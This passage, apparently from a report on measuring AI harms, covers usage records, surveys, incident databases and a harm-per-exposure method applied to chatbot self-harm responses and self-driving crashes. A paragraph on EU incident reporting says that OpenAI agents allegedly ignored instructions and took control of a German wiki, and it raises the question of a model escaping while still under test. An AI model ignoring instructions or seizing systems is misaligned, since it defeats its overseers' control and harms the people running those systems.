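OpenAI develops ChatGPT's model, hosts it and runs the application, so it holds most of the first two kinds. Often, though, several companies each hold a part. For example, Microsoft hosts a model made by the French company Mistral, and other firms build applications on it. Their customers expect confidentiality, so even these companies may not have complete information.

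Suppose a model's host reports that the number of hospitals using the model to sort emergency patients has risen from 5 to 60. The application's developer reports that nurses now accept nearly all of its rankings, and health statistics show that heart patients wait longer at those 60 hospitals than at similar ones. The longer waits alone could be due to a staff shortage, and the two reports without the health statistics would suggest only that the product is popular. Together, the three sources give a regulator a reason to check how the model ranks heart patients and a list of hospitals to contact.

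Governments already collect comparable data from other industries. The UK's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated figures from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it require businesses to answer its surveys. Stein and colleagues suggest starting with a few requests to AI companies and refining them. Voluntary requests are quicker, but the companies that cooperate may not be typical. Companies may also object that figures on use by industry or region would show competitors where to find customers.

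Some of this information has since become public. Anthropic runs a dashboard that shows how people use its Claude models in every US state and in hundreds of occupations, which is close to what Stein and colleagues wanted from hosts. But it covers only one company's products, and that company decides what to include. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that for most kinds of AI harm, data on deployment and use either do not exist or are not public.

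### How developers study usage

Anthropic Insights, an analysis tool formerly called Clio, lets Anthropic staff study conversations without reading them. A language model notes general features of each sampled conversation, such as its topic. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a description of each group. Staff see the groups and their sizes. Anthropic compares this to Google Trends, which shows which searches are popular without showing who made them. The tool can reveal uses that nobody thought to test for before release.

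Anthropic (2026) used this approach in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Earlier editions each covered a single week. The March edition drew on a million conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. For the June edition, the company sampled conversations every day, which revealed patterns that a single week could miss. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

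Other software labelled what each conversation produced. The most common products were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%).

Anthropic also linked usage to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person and left out anyone with fewer than five. People who handed whole tasks to Claude more often were more optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding a new job. They also reported learning as much as other users, but this is weak evidence against a loss of skills because people can lose a skill without noticing. Anthropic accepts that its data do not rule this out. People who already like AI may also be more willing to delegate to it.

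These methods have several blind spots:

- The figures for software developers' use cover only traffic that goes directly to Anthropic. PPC Land noted of the March edition that use through Amazon's and Google's cloud services is separate.
- Anthropic infers occupations from tasks. A shop owner who asks for help with a contract would count towards legal work.
- The survey reached people who already use Claude regularly. About 30% of them worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women.
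- A record of a conversation ends when the conversation does. Anthropic can see that Claude wrote a report, but not whether anyone read it or acted on it.

Frequent use is also a poor guide to importance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. About a third of the sessions were for data analysis, but scientists in a survey rated generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. An assessor who looked only at the sessions might conclude that AI would affect science mainly through data analysis.

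Outsiders have had little chance to check such findings or study their own questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that analyses published by AI companies "often answer the lab's questions". Public collections of conversations are open to anyone but lean towards casual use. In spring 2026 Anthropic therefore let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, design studies of Claude usage. Anthropic collected the data and gave the groups aggregate results, which they analysed independently. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies that outsiders had run on an AI company's own usage data.

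The pilot is an improvement because the company no longer sets all the questions. But the company still chose the groups and controlled the raw data, so an outsider could not easily tell if the sample had left something out.

### Surveys that do not depend on company data

A population survey can include people who use a competitor's product, run a model on their own computer or don't use AI at all. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI. About a quarter do, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to the Census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The polling company Gallup surveys workers, and its *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily.

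The Census and Gallup figures can both be right, because the Census counts firms and Gallup counts people. If nine firms have 10 employees each, one has 910, and only the large firm uses AI, then 10% of firms use it but 91% of employees work for a firm that does. Employees may also use a chatbot without their employer knowing. The gap between 53% and 16% matters even more for estimating exposure, because someone who tried a chatbot twice last year has had far less opportunity to be harmed by it than a daily user.

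Surveys have weaknesses that usage records don't. People forget what they did, and they cannot report AI they never noticed, such as software that rejected their job application. Few people could say how many of the questions they asked an AI last month were about health, but the company that runs it could quickly estimate the number from its records. A good study would use a survey to find out who uses AI and how often, and company records to find out what they use it for.

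Researchers can also use official statistics to measure outcomes without asking anyone about AI. For instance, *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) used a regular US household survey to look for an effect of AI on programmers' jobs, which a later section discusses.

### Field studies and gradual rollout

A field study observes an AI system where people use it, such as in a school or a call centre. It is less artificial than an uplift trial, but it often lacks random assignment. If lonely people talk to chatbots more, for example, comparing heavy and light users would make chatbots appear to cause loneliness even if they had no effect.

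Clinical trials of drugs suggest a way to avoid this problem. Researchers first give a new drug to a few volunteers and watch for serious side effects. They then compare larger groups with and without it, and keep monitoring patients after approval. Some AI safety researchers want similar trials of how chatbots affect mental health. A developer could give a new version to a random 1% of users, leave the rest on the old one, and compare the two groups' wellbeing a month later. If the new version caused no harm, it could go to 10% of users and then to everybody. The developer would need to decide in advance which result would stop the rollout, because it might otherwise be tempted to explain away a bad one.

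Detecting rare harms requires large trials. Suppose one user in 10,000 has a mental health crisis in a given month. A trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including at least one such person. If 100,000 users kept the old version of a chatbot and another 100,000 got a new version that doubled the risk, researchers would expect about 10 cases in the first group and 20 in the second. But a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten even if the two versions were equally safe. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users could easily run a larger trial, which few hospitals could do.

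Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, used a company's staged rollout of an AI assistant to measure its effect on productivity among 5,172 customer-support workers. They compared workers who had the assistant with those who did not have it yet. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

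This design works well for measuring effects on the people who use the system, but less well for effects on everybody else. If the company later hired fewer support workers, the loss would fall on people who were never in the study. To measure effects that spread through a community, researchers would have to introduce a system in some towns or hospitals before others. The number of towns or hospitals, rather than users, would limit how much they could learn.

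### More code, but little sign of more use

Software development provides the best evidence so far that heavy use of AI can have a much smaller effect on what people finally receive. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public records from GitHub, where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools, covering more than 100,000 developers.

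They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, and compared the two from 11 weeks before adoption to 30 weeks after. They chose the earlier year because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. Eastwood's MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, describes the comparison group as developers who didn't use AI. This slightly oversimplifies, since some developers in the 2024 comparison group may have used older AI tools.

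The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A "commit" is a saved set of changes, a "pull request" is a set of changes submitted for colleagues to review, and a "release" is a version packaged for users. Totals may differ slightly from the sum of the columns because of rounding.

| | Autocomplete | Agents supervised in real time | Agents working alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
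| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | 30% |

The totals combine different groups of developers, since the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures come from 2025. The 30% figure for releases excludes agents working alone, because they cannot publish a release on their own. Without these agents, commits still rose by about 145%, so their exclusion explains only a small part of the gap between commits and releases. The estimated effect of supervised agents on releases also varied widely by tool. It was 29% for people who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code, but close to zero for people who adopted OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's supervised agent.

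Developers might have adopted a tool just as they were starting a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it was. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a popular packaging tool, had a lasting effect of about 23%, far below the 109% for supervised agents. The two groups followed similar trends before adoption. The autocomplete result agrees with earlier field experiments.

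Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing code. In their model, if the output of one stage is multiplied by A, the output of the next is multiplied by:

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the weight given to the previous stage's output, and the 0.25 is the weight given to human effort, which stays the same. The exponent of −3 means that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. With that input, the formula gives a 55% increase in the number of files changed, and applying it four more times gives a 9% increase in releases, close to the measured 10%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. Demirer and colleagues chose the model's values to fit these same results, so the close match illustrates their explanation but doesn't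 confirm it.

Evidence from one AI company fits the explanation. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. But AI agents produced so much that even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read it all. The study has no comparison group outside the company, and Anthropic's staff are not typical users of AI.

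The gains shrank again when software reached the public. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps over their first three months did not rise in any of the three app stores with suitable data. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may not have found them yet. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which, and they have no data on software that companies write for their own use.

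A count of fraudulent messages written with AI measures an early stage of fraud, just as a count of lines of code measures an early stage of software development. To gauge the harm, assessors need to measure victims' losses.

### Monitoring duties in the European Union

European law requires some companies to keep assessing their systems after release, a process known as post-market monitoring. Under Article 72 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, must have a monitoring plan and must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice sets a similar duty for the developers covered by the Code, and suggests gathering information through means such as user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, and logs that protect privacy.

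Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither text prescribes a method for analysing the data. Two companies could monitor identical products and reach very different conclusions. Suppose each has a tool that sorted 100,000 job applications last year and wrongly rejected 2% of them. One company counts 12 complaints. The other has experts recheck a random sample of 1,000 applications, finds 20 mistakes and estimates that there were 2,000 in all, which makes its product look far less safe than the first company's.

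Companies should have some freedom to choose their measurements, since a hiring tool and a general chatbot need different ones. But regulators could ask every company to state how often people used its system, how the company looked for problems, and what it compared the results with. Without those facts, a regulator cannot tell a safe product from a poorly monitored one.

### Use that nobody records, and effects that take years

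When people run a model with downloadable weights on their own hardware, no company logs what they do. Stein and colleagues note that many people run such models through cloud providers, which could at least report the amount of computing used. People who want to avoid detection have the most reason to use their own machines, so unrecorded use is likely to include more misuse than recorded use. If a developer tightened its monitoring and scammers switched to a model they could run themselves, the developer would record less misuse even though the number of victims stayed the same.

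Company figures on misuse can mislead in the same way as early COVID-19 counts, because a company that looks harder for misuse finds more of it. Stein and colleagues warn that compulsory reporting could therefore encourage companies to look less hard.

Slow effects are difficult to measure even with good records. If students who rely on chatbots write worse at 25 than they otherwise would have, researchers will find out only years after the students started, when the models they used are no longer in use. By then there may be few similar people who grew up without AI to compare them with. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by using the previous year as a comparison, but that works only while people used AI much less in the previous year. Researchers who want to know how AI affected writing, friendship or professional skill in the 2030s need to measure these things now, including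 in places where few people use AI yet.

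## Incident reports and the rate of harm per use

Usage records rarely show harm, so researchers counting harmful events mostly rely on public incident databases, which draw on news reports. The number of recorded incidents is rising, which could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists write about it more.

### How an event gets into a database

Volunteers send the AI Incident Database (AIID) news articles, court filings and social media posts, and human editors group the reports that describe the same event. The AIID accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so it includes unproven claims. It keeps a separate category for "issues", harms that have not happened yet (*Automating AI Failure Tracking*, 2025). Mengesha and colleagues found that the AIID held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026, and that 123 named people had sent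 in 84% of submissions. Most of them came across an article and passed it on, so the contents depend heavily on what a small group happens to read.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. Software groups news articles about the same event, and language models sort the events into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026. It groups articles only within a rolling four-day window, so it can count a lawsuit reported two months after an accident as another incident. It also includes some general articles about a danger. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases from 2025 that linked chatbots to self-harm and found 77 matching entries. After they removed repeats and general articles, three separate cases remained.

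Combining databases creates more duplicates. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) covers 9,705 entries from three databases, the AIID, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC, and some events appear in more than one of them.

Mengesha and colleagues still think the databases undercount most kinds of harm, because an event must meet six conditions to be included. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI as a cause, and a record must survive. Someone must then report it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. Small differences at each step compound. Using invented percentages, if 80% of the remaining events met each condition, 26% would reach the database. If 50% did, fewer than 2% would.

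Incident databases will probably include a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on American social media, but probably not a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, because no victim can afford to pursue it and no journalist hears of it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and what companies tell investors, found that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. In its data, OpenAI has more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI also has an enormous number of users, so its incident count is weak evidence that its products are more harmful than others.

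A constant bias would matter less for trends. If a database records 1% of cases every year, a doubled count means that cases have doubled. But if it records 2% in the second year, the count doubles with no increase in cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes how public attention brings in more reports, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage. It treats growing underreporting as probably the much stronger effect.

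### What companies have to report

Compulsory reports could fill some of these gaps, but few laws require them so far.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, and in some cases deployers | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the Commission's AI Office | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
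| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California | Starts in January 2027 |

High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications and assessing credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that would let authorities spot harmful patterns. The system was due to start in August 2026, and the table shows the later dates given by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Once it starts, providers will have two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity and type, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

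For general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists these deadlines:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The developer then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Many harms fall below these thresholds. The scam victims in the earlier example lost $200 each, which probably would not count as serious harm to property.

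Two OpenAI cases from 2026 show how unclear the threshold for reporting an incident is. In May, thousands of the company's AI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes the Commission confirming that OpenAI sent it an incident report. Hennis (2026) doubts that the law required one, because nobody died and no vital service stopped (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed that OpenAI filed no formal report in the other case, a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew what had happened. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI made the right decision in either case.

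Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the deadlines in the Code of Practice do not cover an event like the wiki takeover. The Code calls for developers to consider near misses when they reassess their risks, but requires them to report only serious incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

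*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. The request suggests that the Commission had not received complete incident reports. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was studying the answers and could open formal investigations that month.

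The public learns little from any of these reports. In the EU they go to different authorities, and nobody is required to combine or publish them. California and New York don't require publication either. Developers also keep their internal records private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that this prevents outsiders from analysing the causes of incidents or holding developers accountable. News reports therefore remain the main public record of incidents.

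### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that works with such incomplete records. They borrow from epidemiology, where researchers also estimate disease in populations they cannot fully observe. The method compares two periods, usually consecutive years.

The analyst starts by writing a "monitoring question" with four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. For self-driving cars, the question is how many crashes involving injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year. If the question were only whether the cars are getting safer, one analyst might count deaths and another minor vehicle damage.

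The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period, using the strongest evidence available:

| Tier | Method | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source has the figure, such as a register of crashes |
| 2 | Combining proxies | Several partial sources together support an estimate |
| 3 | Expert judgement | No public figures support even a rough estimate, but specialists can give a plausible range |
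| 4 | Abstaining | The experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

The result deserves only as much confidence as its weakest estimate. Incident databases mainly supply a minimum for the true harm, which cannot be smaller than what they have correctly recorded. A language model searches them for entries that match the question. In a small check on two questions, the model agreed with human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with one another.

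The trends in exposure and in harm per exposure together determine the class:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating: investigate urgently and consider regulation | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating: keep watching in case safeguards fail | Receding: continue what works |

If the evidence cannot establish one of the trends, the question is Unclassifiable.

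Self-driving cars are the easiest of the published cases because US rules require companies to report crashes. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles. Mengesha and colleagues give a weight of 91% to Mitigating. Most of the doubt comes from the mileage, which they estimated from industry figures and milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator. To find out whether these cars make roads safer overall, they would also need to know how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

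### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main case is conversations in which people in the United States seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is how many of these conversations include a chatbot response that encourages such thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them. This measure counts harmful responses, which are far more common than injuries.

Incident databases were little help. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The language model estimated that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of these came from two broad reports, including OpenAI's statement about users who show signs of suicidal thoughts. The search software is designed to report no trend when either year has fewer than three matches, as 2024 did.

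Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their estimates from other sources (Tier 2). They took the published number of weekly ChatGPT users, assumed that 18% were in the United States, and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the result up to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to December 2025, that makes about 364,500 relevant conversations a week:

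243 million × 0.0015 = 364,500

OpenAI had also published test results for successive models. From these, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that 60% of responses were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. At 8%, a week in December 2025 would have had about 29,000 conversations with a harmful response. Adding up all the months gives these totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
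|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share (harm per exposure) | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

The paper gives the last division as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3, but its answer of 0.55 is about right. Exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, so the case counts as Mitigating.

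That label is easy to misread. The chatbots gave fewer harmful responses per conversation, but people had so many more conversations that the total number of harmful responses still grew by about two thirds. Anyone planning crisis services would need to know about the 4 million as well as the lower rate.

To estimate how certain the classification is, Mengesha and colleagues simulated many combinations of errors in the harm and exposure estimates. They judged that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Harm per exposure falls in about 82% of the simulations and rises in about 14%. The method treats only the difference between those figures as classifiable, which gives weights of 58.6% for Mitigating, 9.8% for Escalating and 31.6% for Unclassifiable.

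These weights depend heavily on the guesses about error. If the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, Unclassifiable would get the largest weight, about 49%, and Mitigating would get about 39%.

The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm from exposure. A mistake in the number of users would affect both and cancel out of the ratio of harm to exposure. Whether that ratio fell therefore depends almost entirely on the drop from 60% to 8%, which comes from one company's tests of its own models.

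The biggest assumption is that OpenAI's figures hold for every chatbot. By May 2026, Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini, the second most used. If a third of the 2025 conversations took place on other companies' chatbots, and these stayed at 60% all year, there would have been about 5.1 million harmful responses instead of 4 million. The rate would then have fallen to 0.70 of its 2024 level instead of 0.56. That would still be Mitigating, but other chatbots may not have started at 60%.

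Several smaller assumptions also affect the estimate. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to every week since January 2024. They had no test results for models older than GPT-4o, so they extrapolated the 60% for early 2024. OpenAI ran its tests on "challenging" conversations, so the estimated number of harmful responses is probably too high. The method also treats all ages alike, although most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers. Teenagers are keen users of chatbots that play a character, and those may behave quite differently from ChatGPT.

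The yearly totals also don't show that harmful responses fell in the second half of 2025. On the same assumptions, they rose to roughly 600,000 a month in July 2025 and then fell to about 130,000 in December, close to the January 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a rise and fall within a period. Comparing shorter periods would have shown the improvement sooner.

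### Harms the method could not classify

Deliberate attacks proved much harder to classify. One question was how many financial firms with at least 1,000 employees suffered data breaches after AI-enabled cyberattacks. In its yearly reports on breaches, the US telecoms company Verizon counted 117 at financial firms of that size in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the following year. But breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and in most of them the size of the firm was unknown. The organisations that supply Verizon's data also change from year to year, so the fall at large firms may be noise.

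No source recorded which attacks used AI, so Mengesha and colleagues assumed that nearly all sophisticated ones did. They also had no usable figure for exposure, because firms have little reason to report failed attacks. They abstained because they could not establish either trend.

The evidence of harm was somewhat better for investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or voices made with AI). Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. The true number is probably much higher, because victims may not realise that a video was fake, and older surveys suggest that only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government or consumer body.

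Nobody knows how many people came across such scams. Security companies report steep increases in deepfakes, but they measure different things, such as attempts to deceive call centres. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that exposure grew faster than harm, which would make the case Mitigating, but they consider the evidence too weak to say so.

A third case, wrongful arrests after mistaken facial recognition, was also rated Unclassifiable, because nobody systematically counts how many searches state and local police run. Here the result at least identifies the number a government would need to collect.

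Even with perfect data, harm per attempt would be a poor guide to deliberate harm, because AI can also increase the number of attempts, as in the earlier phishing example. Miles driven come from useful travel, whereas extra scam attempts are part of the damage. Mengesha and colleagues consider the whole population a weak measure of exposure because it barely changes. That stability is an advantage for a government deciding how much protection people need, because the number of victims per 1,000 residents would reflect both the extra attempts and their success rate.

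### How AI systems harm children

Incident reports can also help researchers study how harm happens, even when the rate of harm is unknown. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving people under 18, mostly from the OECD monitor. For each, they recorded the kinds of harm and the one failure most directly involved.

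| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Product design, deployment or governance | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour, such as errors | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Some cases show why testing a model alone would miss much of this harm. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to make fake nude images of classmates from ordinary photographs. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so age checks or warnings for users would not have been designed to protect them. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The recognition error was ordinary, but it became serious because nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded.

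Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the total. Their share of the harm AI does to children may not be a third, because police, courts and journalists notice such cases, whereas a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone reports. The number of incidents also rose sharply after 2022, but nobody can turn that rise into a rate without knowing how many children used AI each year.

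The classification of failures is tentative. Two researchers coded the incidents independently, and on a sample of 150 their agreement about failures was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual standard for firm conclusions is 0.80. Their disagreements were often between categories in the same row of the table, such as whether a use was improper or malicious, so the broad split is probably more reliable than the finer categories.

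Developers may still bear substantial responsibility. The largest group includes 146 incidents in which a product encouraged users to rely on it too much or to treat it like a person, and the developer often makes those design choices. Recording only the most direct failure also understates the role of earlier decisions, such as offering an image tool with no restrictions on pictures of real children. Jiao and colleagues did not record which company built or deployed each system, so their data cannot show how to divide the responsibility.

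They want compulsory incident reports to include the child's age group, the setting, and whether the child was using the system. Analysts could then separate children harmed while using a chatbot from those who, like the girls in Almendralejo, were harmed by someone else's use of a system. The two groups need different measures of exposure. For the first, it is the number of children who use the chatbot, and for the second, it is closer to the number whose classmates can get the app.

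## Comparing earlier forecasts with observed effects

Assessors can use incident databases and usage records to check the predictions they made before release. The check is fair only if they wrote those predictions down precisely, because people who know what happened can usually interpret an old warning to fit it.

### What to record before release

Suppose a company is about to release an AI assistant that answers questions about medicines. The invented forecast below is specific enough for a stranger to check a year later.

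| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults who use the assistant in one country |
| Outcome | Hospital visits after a user took a wrong dose that the assistant suggested |
| Period | The 12 months after release |
| Forecast | 200 visits, with an 80% chance that the number falls between 100 and 400 |
| Expected exposure | 10 million users |
| Assumed safeguards | The assistant refuses to give doses for children |
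| Data source | The national poisons register, with two doctors classifying each case |

A year later, the assessor measures exposure and harm using the sources on the list, and checks whether the safeguards stayed the same. The assessor then estimates how many of these people would have gone to hospital without the assistant. Scoring the forecast and revising the model behind it make sense only after these steps. Naming the data source in advance, as researchers do with a clinical trial's main outcome, stops the company from picking a more flattering source later.

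### Was the system more dangerous, or just more popular?

After a year, the register shows 300 visits among 30 million users. That is 50% more than the forecast of 200, so it looks as though the company underestimated the danger. But the forecast implied 20 visits per million users, and the observed rate was 10 per million. The error in the count is the product of the errors in exposure and rate:

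300/200 = (30 million/10 million) × (10/20) = 3 × 0.5 = 1.5

The company underestimated the number of users by a factor of three and overestimated the risk to each user by a factor of two. The total number of patients matters to hospitals because they have to treat all 300. The company mainly needs a better model of how fast people adopt its products.

The lower rate doesn't prove that the assistant was safer than expected, because the extra users may have been at lower risk. Perhaps the 10 million people the forecast covered, many of them elderly and taking several medicines, did have 200 visits, while the 20 million extra users were younger and had only 100. The forecast would then have been exactly right for the people it covered, but the company would find this out only by recording users' ages.

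Some of the 300 would have made a mistake with their medicine anyway. If a comparison with similar non-users suggests that 120 would have gone to hospital regardless, the assistant caused 180 extra visits. That is close to the forecast of 200, but only because its errors in exposure and rate nearly cancel out. The forecast should also have specified whether it counted all visits involving the assistant or only the extra ones.

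Chance explains little of the difference when the numbers are this large. If the forecast had been two visits and the register had recorded three, the same ratios would be almost no evidence of a real difference, because a true average of two produces three or more visits about a third of the time.

Probabilities can be scored with the Brier score described earlier. For a range, statisticians often use the interval score, where lower is better. With an 80% range, it is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. These are the scores for three forecasters when the result is 300:

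| Range | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 400 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 180 to 220 | 40 | 10 × 80 = 800 | 840 |
| 0 to 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The third forecaster was right, but the range was so wide that it would have helped nobody plan.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can look inaccurate because people acted on it and prevented some of the harm. Suppose a company publishes a forecast that its chatbot's dosing advice will lead to 200 hospital visits. Pharmacists then start asking customers whether they got their dose from a chatbot, and only 40 people go to hospital. By a simple comparison, the forecast was five times too high, although publishing it may have prevented 160 visits.

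People can excuse any failed prediction of harm by saying that the warning prevented it, so that claim needs evidence. The year 2000 computer bug is a well-known example. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and few serious failures followed. Many people credited the repairs, but critics pointed out that countries that had spent much less also had few failures.

An assessor can make two forecasts, one assuming current safeguards and one assuming a likely response to the warning. If some regions respond earlier than others, the late ones show roughly what would have happened without the response. The assessor can also record the steps by which the response should work. For example, if pharmacists stopped 150 customers from taking a wrong dose, the company has a reasonable case that the warning worked. If they stopped only three, the original forecast was probably too high.

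Nothing can prove a vague warning wrong. "AI may disrupt employment in the coming years" has no size, date or measure, so it fits both a mild slowdown in hiring and mass unemployment. A forecaster who wants credit for such a warning should have to say what result would have counted against it.

A correct forecast can look wrong if it is checked before most of the effects have appeared. If doctors typically recognise 20% of the cases of some harm within a year, 60 cases recorded in the first year suggest an eventual total of about 300. Insurers routinely make this kind of correction for claims that customers have not yet filed. The correction relies on past experience of how long reports take, and there is little such experience for harms such as students losing the ability to write.

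### What happened when people checked environmental predictions

Environmental impact assessment is a useful precedent because the assessments contained specific predictions about dams, mines and ports, and researchers later compared some of them with the observed effects. *Post-development audits to investigate the accuracy of environmental impact predictions* (Bisset, 1984) examined four large British developments whose assessments contained 791 predictions. Bisset could check only 77 of them and judged 57 to be probably accurate, which is 74% of the predictions checked but only 7% of the total.

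*The precision and accuracy of U.S. environmental impact statements* (Culhane, 1987) examined 239 forecasts from 29 statements. Few were clearly wrong, largely because so many were vague. *How accurate are environmental impact predictions?* (Buckley, 1991) examined quantified, testable predictions in Australia. Their average accuracy was 44%, on a measure that compares the size of the predicted and actual effects. The average was 33% for predictions where the actual impact was worse than predicted, and 53% for the rest.

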